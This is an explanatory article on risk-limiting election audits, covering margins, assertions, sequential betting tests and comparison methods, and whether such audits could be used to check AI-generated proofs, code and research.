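# Risk-limiting election audits as a model for checking AI-produced proofs, code and research

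## What a risk-limiting audit is and why it might suit AI work

A risk-limiting audit checks an election result against the paper ballots. Machines count the ballots and officials report a winner. People then draw some ballots at random and read them by eye, stopping once the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. Without that evidence, they draw more and may end up counting every ballot by hand. If a full hand count disagrees with the machine result, the hand count replaces it. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the method in 2008. According to Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audits*, Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017 and Rhode Island the second in 2020. Georgia opened a public audit in May 2026 with rolls of ten-sided dice (Homan 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*).

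The method may also be useful for checking AI work. AI systems now produce proofs, programs and research reports faster than experts can read them, but someone still has to decide whether to rely on the conclusions. Checking a small random sample of the work would help a great deal if it guaranteed a limit on the chance of accepting a wrong conclusion. Whether it can offer that guarantee depends on what makes the method work for elections.

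### One election from start to end

In February 2008, voters in the Kentfield school district of Marin County, California, decided on Measure A, a property tax for local schools that needed a two-thirds majority. The first count showed 4,216 votes for and 1,661 against, so the reported outcome was that the measure passed. Its margin, meaning the amount of error the count could contain before the outcome changed, was 298 votes above the threshold. The audit that followed was the first risk-limiting audit of a live election, and *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes it in detail.

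The auditors accepted up to a 25% chance of missing a wrong outcome, a loose limit that they thought suitable for a trial run. The ballots were sorted into 18 batches by precinct and voting method. The auditors left two batches unread, the provisional ballots and the postal ballots of a precinct with six registered voters. They assumed the worst about both, which accounted for 195 votes of the 298-vote margin. For the measure to have failed, the other 16 batches had to contain errors totaling at least 103 votes in its favor. If each of those batches was off by four votes or fewer, the total error could be at most 64 votes, so a wrong outcome required at least one batch to be off by more than four.

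The audit sampled six of the eight polling-place batches and six of the eight postal batches, chosen by rolling a ten-sided die. If exactly one batch was bad, the sample had a two-in-eight chance of missing it, which is the 25%. With more bad batches, the chance of missing them all was smaller. Staff counted 4,336 of the 6,157 ballots by hand in a day and three-quarters, which cost $1,501. No batch was off by more than four votes, and the audit ended there. If the sample had failed to confirm the result, the protocol called for counting every ballot by hand.

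Auditors had to read seven in ten ballots in this contest, but Hall and colleagues regard it as virtually a worst case because it was small and close. Their audit of a county-wide measure in Marin that November needed only 3,347 of 121,295 ballots.

### What the risk limit promises

The 25% in Marin was the audit's risk limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines this as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. An outcome is wrong if a full hand count of the paper would show a different winner. The limit applies whatever caused the error, including programming bugs, broken equipment and deliberate fraud. *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (Stark, 2023) also requires that the procedure never alter a correct outcome. Audits meet this requirement because only a full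 count can overturn a result, so an unlucky sample from a correctly counted election only leads to extra work.

A 5% risk limit means that if the reported result is wrong, it has at most a 5% chance of being accepted without a full count. It doesn't mean that an accepted result is 95% likely to be right, because that also depends on how often the machines err, which the risk limit doesn't measure. Suppose, for illustration, that officials audit 1,000 contests at a 5% limit and the machines named the wrong winner in 100 of them. On average, the audits will send at least 95 of those 100 to a full count, leaving at most five wrong winners among the 1,000 final results. If the machines had named the wrong winner in all 1,000, up to 50 wrong winners could remain on average, and every result accepted from a sample would be wrong, even though each audit met its 5% limit.

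Some statisticians would rather know the probability that the reported outcome is wrong. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) describes an audit that stops when the computed value of this probability falls below a chosen level. The auditor must start with a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before looking at any ballots. Rivest thinks this approach is closer to how people ordinarily reason about chance, and it handles complicated voting rules easily. The drawback is that the result depends on the prior. Years of past audits might suggest a sensible prior for a county's scanners, but it is much less clear where one would come from for a new AI system working on an unfamiliar kind of problem. This is one reason to prefer a guarantee that doesn't require a prior.

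### From finding an error to limiting the risk

California has required a hand count in a random 1% of precincts since 1965, which is a reasonable check for gross malfunction. But Stark (2008), in *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits*, pointed out that no fixed percentage below 100 gives high confidence in every contest. The error needed to change a winner depends on the margin, and the chance of catching it depends on the number and size of the precincts.

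Other researchers had already tried to improve on this by working out how many precincts to draw so that, if there was enough error to change the winner, the sample would very probably contain at least one mistake. A sample with no mistakes then confirmed the outcome. But hand counts routinely turn up small discrepancies, and Stark objected that once one appears, these rules give no guidance on whether to accept the result, draw more precincts or recount everything. He called such procedures incomplete, because a complete one always ends by either confirming the outcome or requiring a full recount.

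His remedy was to turn the audit into a statistical test that assumes the reported outcome is wrong, which puts the burden of proof on the reported winner. Counting continues until the sample provides enough evidence to reject that assumption. Auditors using the older approach ask whether a wrong outcome would probably have left at least one error in the sample, whereas in a risk-limiting audit they ask whether it would probably have left more error than the sample contains.

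The difference matters because small errors are nearly always present. People make faint marks or rest the pen on the paper, and scanners misread them. *Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits Using Convex Optimization* analyzes data from the 2008 Minnesota Senate race and suggests that a small share of ballots in real elections are miscounted. In Yolo County, California, Hall and colleagues audited a school tax that had passed by 17,179 votes. Six batches, holding 2,585 ballots, contained two errors, one vote in each direction. If any error had required a full hand count, the county would have had to count all 36,418 ballots. But two one-vote errors could not plausibly threaten a margin of that size, so the audit stopped. That same month, Boulder County, Colorado, held an audit that its organizer also called risk-limiting. It found errors in some contests, but the plan had no rule for what to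 do next, and Hall and colleagues do not accept the label.

### Polling and comparison

Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) compares three ways auditors can sample. In a polling audit, they read randomly drawn ballots and look only at how the votes divide. In a batch comparison audit, they hand count randomly drawn batches and compare each total with the machine's subtotal for that batch, as in Marin. In a ballot comparison audit, they compare individual ballots with the machine's record of how it read each one.

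Ballot comparison usually requires auditors to read the fewest ballots, but it works only if they can match each machine record to its paper ballot. That is often hard. In *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) explain that scanners into which voters feed their own ballots deliberately randomize the ballots' order to keep votes secret. AI work has no secret ballot to protect, and whoever commissions it can require a log of every intermediate result, so matching may be easier than in an election.

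### Why AI work looks like a candidate

People who rely on AI work are in much the same position as election officials. A fast machine that nobody has strong grounds to trust has produced a very long record, and reading all of it would take more skilled time than anyone can spare. The people waiting for the answer care mainly about the conclusion, such as who won, whether the theorem holds or whether the treatment works. A misread ballot or a slip in a side calculation matters to them only if it changes the conclusion.

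The election method is attractive for AI work because the auditor does not have to understand the machine. Lindeman and Stark ask that voting systems be "software independent", meaning that an undetected fault in the software should be unable to cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Well-kept paper ballots provide this, and the audit checks the reported outcome against them. If something could serve the same purpose for AI work, a reader could rely on a conclusion without first deciding whether the system that produced it is honest or competent.

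As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proposed in print that AI work should undergo a risk-limiting audit. The nearest proposals borrow from factories, where inspectors have long accepted or rejected whole batches of goods after checking a sample. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) treat an AI-written document as a set of claims. A reviewer checks a fixed number of them at random, and the document passes if none of those is found to be false. If two claims are false and the reviewer checks five, a document of 10 claims passes 22% of the time and a document of 80 claims passes 88% of the time. Padding a document with true statements therefore makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass weaker evidence that it contains no false claims. Bańka and Chudziak built their test documents from claims with known labels and assumed a reviewer who never makes mistakes,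 so the figures show the effect of sampling but don't measure how often real AI output is false.

Their model has no margin, because a single false claim makes the whole document unreliable. By their formula, a reviewer would have to check 62 of 80 claims to keep the chance of passing a document with two false ones to 5%. If the document's conclusion failed only when at least ten claims were false, 20 checks, all clean, would give the same protection. This kind of margin is the main reason an election audit can check relatively few ballots.

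*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it offers a numerical guarantee. An automated judge scores many AI responses for safety, and the scores determine which ones a human reviews. The method ensures that, of the responses a human would call unsafe, no more than a chosen fraction escape review. This limits the error rate across thousands of separate decisions but lets some unsafe responses through by design. That may be tolerable when each response stands alone, but someone who must accept or reject the conclusion of one long piece of work needs a different guarantee.

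Some software teams review a random 10% of their AI agents' work, a rule with the same two faults as California's 1% law. The fraction stays the same whatever the risk, and the rule doesn't specify what to do when the sample turns up defects. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, points out both faults in the 10% rule, though it considers the rule better than none.

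So the case for borrowing the election method rests on analogy, and the analogy has to hold for each of the parts that the guarantee needs. There are five:

- A margin. The conclusion must be able to absorb a known amount of error. Measure A could lose 298 votes and still pass, whereas a single false step can sink a proof.
- A list of units. Auditors draw from a manifest, a complete list of the ballots or batches, which they compile without relying on the voting machines. Lindeman and Stark warn that an inaccurate manifest can make the stated risk limit incorrect. For AI work somebody must first decide what a unit is: a step, a test, a data point.
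- A trusted record. There must be something to check each unit against, as the paper ballot serves to check the scanner. Without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact, Lindeman and Stark write, an audit "might be mere theater".
- A random draw that the producer cannot foresee. Rivest wants the random numbers generated only after officials have published the outcome and the machine's ballot records. Anyone who knew the sample in advance could confine the tampering to ballots that no auditor will read.
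- A full count. When the sample does not settle the question, somebody must be able to check every unit and must be bound to do so. An election office can always hire more people to count paper, at a price. For a proof or a program that no person could read in a lifetime, it is an open question what would take the place of that count.

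## Breaking an outcome into statements that have a margin

Measure A had a single threshold to clear, so it had a single margin. Other contests have several losers, several winners, or many rounds of counting. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) introduced a framework, SHANGRLA, that treats nearly all of them alike. It replaces the outcome with a set of assertions, which are simple statements about the paper ballots such as "Alice got more votes than Bob". If every assertion is true, the reported winner really won. Auditors test the assertions and confirm the outcome once all of them have passed.

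### From ballots to scores

Suppose 1,000 people vote and the machines report 450 votes for Alice, 350 for Bob and 150 for Carol, with 50 blank ballots. Alice won if she beat Bob and beat Carol, so the audit needs two assertions.

To test "Alice beat Bob", auditors give each ballot a number: 1 for a vote for Alice, 0 for a vote for Bob, and 1/2 for anything else. Stark calls this kind of scoring rule an assorter. A vote for Alice is as far above 1/2 as a vote for Bob is below it, so the assertion is true exactly when the average over all the ballots is greater than 1/2. "Alice beat Carol" works the same way, with votes for Carol scoring 0.

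| Reported vote | Ballots | Score for "Alice beat Bob" | Score for "Alice beat Carol" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 450 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 350 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Carol | 150 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blank | 50 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.65 |

These averages come from the machines' record, and the audit has to establish that the averages on paper are also above 1/2. A polling audit needs only the scores of the sampled paper ballots. In a comparison audit, people also score the machine's record of each sampled ballot and subtract the paper score from the machine score. A positive difference is an overstatement, an error that made Alice's lead look larger than it was. If the machine recorded a vote for Alice and the paper shows one for Bob, the overstatement is 1. If the paper is blank instead, the overstatement is 1/2. "Alice beat Bob" remains true as long as the overstatements average less than 0.05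 per ballot, the difference between 0.55 and 1/2. Stark rescales this condition into an average above 1/2, which lets auditors use the same statistical test for both kinds of audit.

Other voting rules need other scores. For a measure that requires two-thirds of the vote, Stark's formula gives 3/4 to a yes vote, 0 to a no vote and 1/2 to a blank ballot. If exactly two-thirds vote yes, the average score is 1/2. The scores for the 5,877 votes in the first count of Measure A average 0.538. When a contest has several winners, each must have beaten every loser, so a contest with three winners and five losers needs 15 assertions.

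### Why many assertions need no correction

Running many statistical tests usually calls for a correction, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. A risk-limiting audit can do without one. Suppose the risk limit is 5% and Bob really won. Then "Alice beat Bob" is false, and its test has at most a 5% chance of passing it. The audit accepts the outcome only if every assertion passes, including this one, so adding "Alice beat Carol" can make a wrong acceptance less likely but never more likely. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, write the argument as an inequality, which in this case reads:

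P(every assertion passes) ≤ P(the false assertion passes) ≤ 5%

The argument fails if a single pass is enough for acceptance. Heitzmann (2026), in *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections*, simulated a badly designed audit that tested nine false statements, each with a 3.9% chance of passing, and accepted the conclusion if any of them passed. It wrongly accepted the conclusion in 30% of 50,000 trials. Someone who accepts a conclusion if any one of nine separate arguments for it survives a spot check runs the same risk.

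### Assertions stronger than the outcome requires

In the contest between Alice, Bob and Carol, the two assertions are both true exactly when Alice won. For some voting rules, auditors have only found assertions that are sufficient but not necessary, so the reported winner may have won even if one of them is false.

Instant-runoff voting is the main example. Voters rank the candidates. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, pass those ballots to the next choice marked on them, and repeat until one candidate is left. *You can do RLAs for IRV* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) describes the first trial audit of such a contest, the 2019 race for San Francisco district attorney. Four candidates can leave the race in 24 different orders, and six of those end with the reported winner. The auditors only had to rule out the other 18, without determining which of the six took place,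 and 11 assertions were enough. After a sample of 200 ballots, the measured risk was 0.3%, below the 5% limit. The trial tested the procedure rather than the election result, because it covered only postal votes, which Suzy Loftus won, whereas Chesa Boudin won the election as a whole.

One useful type of assertion compares the lowest tally a candidate could have with the highest tally a rival could reach. Suppose 40 voters rank Alice first, 35 rank Bob first and 25 rank Carol first. Of Carol's voters, 15 put Alice second and 10 put Bob second. Carol is eliminated, and Alice beats Bob by 55 to 45. But Alice has only 40 first choices, and Bob could collect 45 ballots while she is still in the race, so the assertion that her lowest tally exceeds his highest is false even though she won. An audit that relied on it would probably end in a full count, which would confirm Alice's win.

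A poor choice of assertions wastes work but does not raise the risk of accepting a wrong winner. Even with well-chosen assertions, Blom and colleagues expect instant-runoff audits to reach an unnecessary full count more often than audits of simpler contests with the same margin, because an unlucky sample may keep any one of several tests from passing.

In San Francisco, software looked for a set of assertions that would take little work to check. A diagram showed every elimination order with a different winner and the assertion that ruled it out, so nobody had to trust the software. If an AI system proposed the assertions for its own work, a reader would need some comparable way to confirm that they imply the conclusion. Otherwise the audit might confirm every assertion without establishing the conclusion.

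### The tightest assertion sets the workload

Stark defines the margin of an assertion as twice its reported average score, minus 1. For "Alice beat Bob" the margin is 0.10, and for "Alice beat Carol" it is 0.30. In a contest like this one, the margin equals the difference between the two candidates' votes as a share of all ballots.

The margin determines how many ballots have to be wrong before the assertion fails. At least 50 of the 1,000 ballots must have been misread if Alice did not really beat Bob, and at least 150 if she did not beat Carol. The auditors draw ballots and compare them with their records. If 50 ballots were misread, they would have to draw 57 for the chance of finding no errors to fall below 5%. If 150 were misread, 19 would be enough. The same sample can test both assertions, so an audit that finds no errors needs 57 ballots in total.

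The same thing happens in more complicated contests, such as those using the single transferable vote, which extends instant-runoff voting to several seats. A candidate who reaches a set number of votes, the quota, wins a seat. Officials pass on the surplus votes above the quota by moving all the winner's ballots to their next choices at a fraction of their value.

Minneapolis used this system in 2021 to fill two seats on its Board of Estimate and Taxation. S. Brandt had 42,672 first choices, S. Pree-Stinson 25,597, P. Salica 20,786 and K. Nikiforakis 5,815, and there were 755 write-in votes. Officials first removed Nikiforakis and the write-ins, who could not mathematically win. In *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections* (2024), Blom, Stuckey and colleagues check that step with four assertions, which compare each of the two leaders with Nikiforakis and with the write-ins. They estimate that the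 four assertions need samples of 20, 27, 35 and 69 ballots, so checking the whole step needs the largest of these, 69 ballots.

Those 69 ballots confirm only that the minor candidates lost. Confirming both winners takes four more assertions. One is that Brandt reached the quota, which takes 34 ballots to confirm. Two others set a lower and an upper limit on the fraction at which Brandt's ballots transferred to other candidates, and take 184 and 131 ballots. The last is that Pree-Stinson stayed ahead of Salica. It takes 194 ballots, the most of any assertion, so the full audit needs 194 of the roughly 95,600 valid ballots. These estimates assume a 10% risk limit and two overstatements in every 1,000 ballots.

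An earlier method needed 402 ballots to confirm the same winners in the same contest, about twice as many, because it used different assertions. It had no lower limit on the transfer fraction, so auditors had to assume that Pree-Stinson might have received nothing from Brandt's surplus. The actual fraction was 0.281. Once auditors have shown that it was at least 0.241, they can credit Pree-Stinson with some of those votes, which widens the lead over Salica. A limit closer to the true fraction would widen the lead further but take more ballots to confirm.

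Sometimes no known set of assertions can be checked with a practical number of ballots. In *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections*, Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025) tested 513 Scottish council contests in which at least one candidate had won on first choices. With samples of up to 2,500 ballots, in contests that averaged just under 5,500, they could confirm every winner in 58% of the three-seat contests and 32% of the four-seat ones. In most of the others they could confirm some of the winners. A partial audit like this may still be useful for AI work that reports several findings, if readers are told which ones the audit confirmed.

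### When the margin is hard to find

In a two-candidate race, subtraction gives the margin. In an instant-runoff count, subtracting the final totals of the last two candidates can badly overstate it. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) includes an example in which 17 ballots would have to change to reverse the final round, but changing three is enough to produce a different winner. Those three ballots alter an earlier elimination, which changes the rounds that follow.

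The true margin is the smallest number of ballots that would have to be altered to change who wins. Finding it requires searching through the other ways the count could have gone. For instant-runoff elections this is NP-hard, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the number of candidates grows. Computers can usually solve real instant-runoff contests in reasonable time, but single-transferable-vote contests are harder. The program in *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2025) took about a second to find that altering three ballots could change the result in the Glasgow ward of Pollokshields. For the Irish constituency of Meath, with 15 candidates and about 64,000 votes, it reached its three-hour limit having established only that the margin was between 854 and 1,113 ballots.

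An audit can proceed without the exact margin. If at least 854 ballots must be wrong before the winners change, auditors can plan for a margin of 854, though they may read more ballots than necessary. Assertions also provide a lower limit, because the election's margin cannot be smaller than the number of ballots needed to falsify the tightest assertion. Auditors cannot safely guess the margin from how close the count looked.

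Two contests that Heitzmann analyzes show that a narrow margin in one round of counting may or may not affect who wins. In a Portland city council race in 2024, two candidates tied for last place in the sixth round with 1,141 votes each. One vote either way would have changed who was eliminated first, but both were certain to be eliminated before the ninth round, and the winners would have been the same. In a Scottish ward in 2012, Henry Anderson reached the quota of 923 with 0.37 of a vote to spare. Because he had already won his seat, ballots that would have come to him later skipped him. If a change to one ballot had left him just short of the quota, he would have received those ballots and passed on more votes to Wilma Lumsden, a candidate from his own party, who would then have taken the last seat from Alan Jack.

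The margin also depends on the counting rule. Under a variant called Meek's method, which lets elected candidates keep receiving votes and recalculates the surplus each time, Lumsden wins that last seat and the smallest margin an auditor has to check is about 47 votes. Only one of the two rules makes a full count of these same ballots unavoidable.

### Totals and chains

To audit another kind of conclusion this way, an auditor needs units of work that a checker can score one at a time, a rule that connects the scores to the conclusion, and a way to compute how far the reported scores are from the point where the conclusion flips. In an election, the voting rule supplies these. According to *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023), each voting rule needs its own translation into lists of scores, but existing statistical tests apply once that translation is found. Finding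 the translation is likely to be the hard part for AI work too.

Finding statements that have a margin is easy when the conclusion rests on a total. Suppose an AI system compares 10,000 pairs of answers from two chatbots and reports that the first chatbot gave the better answer in 5,600 pairs and the second in 4,400. A reviewer can score each pair 1, 0 or 1/2, like a ballot. The margin is 0.12, and at least 600 judgments would have to be reversed before the first chatbot lost its lead. The reviewer can draw pairs at random and judge them again.

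This works because no single pair can change the total by more than a fixed amount. Stark calls such a limit "key to auditing". Without it, one extreme error could make the result wrong, and ruling that out would take a prohibitively large sample.

A 1,000-step argument in which each step depends on the one before has no such protection. A checker can still score each step 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, but the conclusion needs an average of exactly 1, so a single bad step breaks it. To have a 95% chance of drawing that step, the checker must read 950 steps. "Alice beat Bob" could withstand almost 50 bad ballots, so 57 draws gave the same assurance.

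A result reached through a chain of steps can sometimes be checked without checking each step. An instant-runoff count is a chain of eliminations, each dependent on the last, but the San Francisco auditors avoided checking it round by round by finding totals on the ballots that ruled out every other winner. Heitzmann takes a related approach to transferable-vote counts. He maps every course the count could take if the tallies were off by up to a chosen number of votes. If all of those courses end with the same winners, the auditors only have to show that the true count follows one of them. In Portland, the courses that split at the tie soon rejoin, but in the Scottish ward they end with different winners.

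AI work that proceeds in steps raises the same question of whether an early error disappears before the end or reaches the conclusion. In a robust computation, the final output stays the same even if a small share of the intermediate answers are wrong, so auditors have a margin to check against that an ordinary proof lacks.

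## Sampling until the evidence is strong enough

The margin determines how much error would overturn an outcome. Auditors also need a rule for deciding, as they draw ballots one by one, when the sample is strong enough evidence that the real error is smaller than that. According to Waudby-Smith and colleagues, most risk-limiting audits since about 2009 have used tests that stay valid however often auditors check the running result. These tests are easiest to understand as bets.

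### A bet against the claim that the winner lost

The audit can be pictured as a gambler betting against its starting assumption, that the reported winner lost. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and, before the auditors draw each ballot, bets part of it at even odds that the ballot will be for the reported winner. If the reported winner lost, these bets are unfavorable and the stake is unlikely to grow large. A large stake is therefore evidence that the assumption is false. The audit stops when the stake reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5%.

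Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 55% to 45% in a large election with no blank ballots. The gambler bets a tenth of the current stake on Alice for each ballot, so a ballot for Alice multiplies the stake by 1.1 and a ballot for Bob by 0.9. If the first four ballots are for Alice, Alice, Bob and Alice, the stake goes from 1 to 1.10, 1.21, 1.09 and 1.20. In a tied election the two multipliers average 1, and if Bob is ahead they average less than 1. If Alice really has 55% of the votes, the stake tends to grow. A sample of 600 ballots with 330 for Alice brings it to just over 20, and the audit can stop.

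Lindeman, Stark and Yates introduced this method, called BRAVO, for polling audits in their 2012 paper *BRAVO*. Each multiplier is the probability of drawing a ballot for the candidate if the reported shares are right, divided by that probability in a tie. Since the probability in a tie is one half, the multiplier is twice the candidate's reported share of the vote. The statistician Abraham Wald developed tests based on this kind of running ratio in the 1940s.

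Anyone watching such an audit can check the calculation by hand. Verified Voting's *Report on Second Risk-Limiting Audit under AB 2023 in Monterey County, California* describes an audit that used only multiplication in its calculations and no data exported from the voting system. However, the audit would have required a lot of hand counting if the margin had been small.

### Why auditors may look after every ballot

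The guarantee comes from a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a gambler starts with 1, can never fall below zero and never gets a favorable bet, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. In symbols, with M_t for the stake after t ballots and α for the risk limit, Ville's inequality is:

P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

To see why, suppose many gamblers play this game and each one quits on reaching 20. Since no bet is favorable, their final stakes cannot average more than 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those gamblers alone would push the average above 1. So at most 5% can reach 20, no matter how long they play.

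An ordinary significance test has no such protection, because it assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose the election is tied. An auditor who plans to read five ballots, and to accept Alice's win only if all five are for her, has a 3.1% chance of wrongly accepting it. Requiring at least seven out of eight gives a 3.5% chance, and requiring at least nine out of 11 gives 3.3%. Each plan alone meets a 5% limit. But an auditor who checks after five, eight and 11 ballots, and accepts the win as soon as one of these requirements is met, has a 6.3% chance of error. As the number of checks grows, that chance approaches 100%. A reviewer of AI work who reruns an ordinary test after each item, and stops when it passes, makes the same mistake.

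BRAVO lets auditors stop early when the evidence is good and carry on when it isn't, but this flexibility requires a higher threshold. A test planned for exactly 600 ballots could accept Alice's win with 321 votes for her, whereas BRAVO needs 330 at that point.

The inequality allows many kinds of bet, as long as the gambler chooses each one before seeing the next ballot. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) multiplies together the stakes from bets on several seats and applies the same inequality to the product.

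### Bets that learn from the sample

BRAVO works well when the reported shares are close to the truth, but it can fail badly when the machines named the right winner and exaggerated the lead. Suppose they reported 60% for Alice, who really won with 52%. BRAVO's multipliers are then 1.2 and 0.8, and the gambler is betting too much. Over 100 typical ballots, with 52 for Alice, the stake shrinks to about 0.3. The audit will probably go to a full count, which will confirm that Alice won.

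Stark's *ALPHA* (2022) fixes this by letting the bets depend on the ballots already read. The auditors start with a guess at Alice's share, usually the reported one, and average it with the sample as they read more ballots. If they give the guess of 60% the same weight as 100 ballots, and 520 of the first 1,000 ballots are for Alice, their estimate falls to 52.7%. The multipliers become about 1.05 and 0.95, and the stake now tends to grow. The guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on earlier ballots.

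ALPHA also lets auditors set each ballot aside once they have read it, which BRAVO's calculation does not allow for. Suppose 1,000 people voted and 60 of the first 100 ballots are for Alice. If the election was tied, the other 900 ballots must contain only 440 votes for her, or 48.9%. The next vote for Alice is then slightly stronger evidence against a tie than it would be if the ballots went back into the pile. The general rule, which covers blank ballots too, is:

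M_t = M_(t−1) × [1 + λ_t(x_t − μ_t)]

Here x_t is the new ballot's score for "Alice beat Bob" (1, 0 or 1/2, as before), and μ_t is the average score the unread ballots would have if the election were tied. λ_t sets the size of the bet and can be anything from 0 to 1/μ_t, a range that keeps the stake from becoming negative. In the first example μ_t was 1/2 and λ_t was 0.2.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues use the same kind of bet to estimate the result as well as test it. Their method, RiLACS, bets against every possible average score instead of only 1/2. Auditors can rule out a value once the stake against it reaches 20, and the lowest value left is a lower bound on Alice's average. They may stop once this bound passes 1/2. In one simulation of a tied election, the bound passed 45% after 975 ballots but never passed 50%. The bound has at least a 95% chance of being right at all sample sizes at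 once, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of being right at any one sample size. Auditors can therefore continue after confirming the winner to learn how large the lead must be. Stark's 2023 version of ALPHA includes the RiLACS bets as one family among others.

### The Bayesian alternative

The Bayesian audit that Rivest describes stops when the computed probability of a wrong reported outcome falls low enough. Auditors estimate this probability by using the votes they have read to simulate many possible results for the unread ballots, then counting how often the reported winner loses. Rivest and Shen point out in *A Bayesian Method for Auditing Elections* (2012) that auditors don't have to compute a margin before starting.

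A Bayesian audit can also stop sooner. Suppose the auditors start by treating every vote share as equally likely, and 60 of the first 100 ballots are for Alice. The computed probability that Bob won is about 2.3%, so the audit stops. After the same 100 ballots, the gambler in the first example would have a stake of only 4.5.

Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2020), in *Bayesian Audits Are Average But Risk-Limiting Audits are Above Average*, object that this probability is an average over imagined elections, weighted by an invented prior. Vora (2019), in *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections*, similarly notes that the risk in a close election can be larger than the average. Many of the imagined elections are landslides, which an audit is very unlikely to get wrong, so they lower the average.

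In a close contest, a Bayesian audit with a 5% threshold can accept the wrong winner more than 5% of the time. Rivest suggests a first sample of at least 20 votes in a yes-or-no contest. With the same prior as before, if 14 of 20 sampled votes are for Alice, the probability that Bob won is 3.9%, so the audit accepts her victory. But if Bob actually won by a tiny margin, at least 14 of the 20 votes will be for Alice 5.8% of the time, and each later look at a larger sample adds to the chance of wrongly accepting her victory.

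Auditors can close the gap with a stricter threshold. In *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*, Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020) proved that this works for any prior in a two-candidate contest with no invalid votes. In the case above, a 2% threshold would require Alice to get at least 15 of the 20 votes, which would happen 2.1% of the time if she had narrowly lost. That leaves part of the risk limit for later checks as the sample grows.

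A low average risk offers little reassurance to someone relying on a single AI conclusion if that conclusion is a close call or its producer has tried to make it look convincing.

### What a record of each ballot adds

All the calculations so far are for polling audits. In a ballot comparison audit, the gambler bets that the machine's records do not overstate the winner's lead. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* derives a widely used version, the Kaplan-Markov test, from Ville's inequality. It computes a measured risk P, which is 1 divided by the gambler's stake:

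P = (1 − m/2γ)^n × (1 − 1/2γ)^(−o₁) × (1 − 1/γ)^(−o₂) × (1 + 1/2γ)^(−u₁) × (1 + 1/γ)^(−u₂)

The auditors have read n ballots, and m is the margin. Of the ballots read, o₁ had records that overstated Alice's lead by one vote, and o₂ had records that overstated it by two. Similarly, u₁ and u₂ count the ballots whose records understated her lead by one vote and by two. The audit stops when P is no greater than the risk limit.

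The remaining symbol, γ, is an inflation factor slightly above 1. If it were exactly 1, a single two-vote overstatement would reduce the stake to zero, and only a full count could end the audit. That would be a harsh penalty, since fetching the wrong ballot from a box can cause such an overstatement. The usual value, 1.03905, makes a two-vote overstatement require five times as many extra ballots as a one-vote overstatement.

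With a 5% risk limit, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Errors in the sample | Ballots needed, 10% margin | Ballots needed, 1% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 622 |
| One one-vote understatement | 53 | 540 |
| One one-vote overstatement | 75 | 758 |
| One two-vote overstatement | 128 | 1,302 |

The 1,000-ballot contest between Alice, Bob and Carol had a smallest margin of 10%, and its audit needed a sample of only 57 ballots. The auditors never drew the same ballot twice. Allowing repeats, as the Kaplan-Markov formula does, raises the sample to 59, and the inflation factor adds another two.

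An overstatement lengthens the audit more than an understatement shortens it, so frequent errors can force an unnecessary full count. With a 10% margin, the stake stops growing once about 7.5% of ballots contain a one-vote overstatement, although such errors could change the winner only if they reached 10%.

*Super-Simple Simultaneous Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2010) extended this approach to several contests at once. Auditors treat each error as if it affected the contest with the smallest margin. They may read more ballots than necessary, but they only have to count the errors of each type.

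### How the work grows as the margin shrinks

The difference between polling and comparison is very large in close contests. The figures below use a 5% risk limit and assume that the reported results are exactly right. The batch comparison figures are only rough estimates of the work because they treat each batch of 500 ballots as one large ballot.

| Method | Sample grows with | 10% margin | 1% margin |
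|---|---|---|---|
| Polling, on average | 1/margin² | 608 | about 60,000 |
| Ballot comparison | 1/margin | 61 | 622 |
| Batch comparison | batch size/margin | 30,500 | 311,000 |

In a polling audit, nearly half the ballots reduce the gambler's stake even when the count is perfect, because they are votes for Bob. A ballot for Alice multiplies the stake by 1 + m and one for Bob multiplies it by 1 − m, so most of the gains and losses cancel. To find out what is left, take the average logarithm of the multiplier when Alice's share is (1 + m)/2:

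(1 + m)/2 × ln(1 + m) + (1 − m)/2 × ln(1 − m) ≈ m²/2

The stake has to grow to 1/α, where α is the risk limit, so the audit needs about 2 ln(1/α)/m² ballots for a margin of m. At a 5% risk limit, that is roughly 6/m². A margin one-tenth as large requires 100 times as many ballots.

In a comparison audit, a vote for Bob that the machine recorded correctly is evidence that the count is sound. Each accurate record raises the logarithm of the stake by about m/2γ, so the audit needs about 2γ ln(1/α)/m ballots, or 6.2/m at a 5% limit. If the margin is one-tenth as large, the audit needs only ten times as many ballots.

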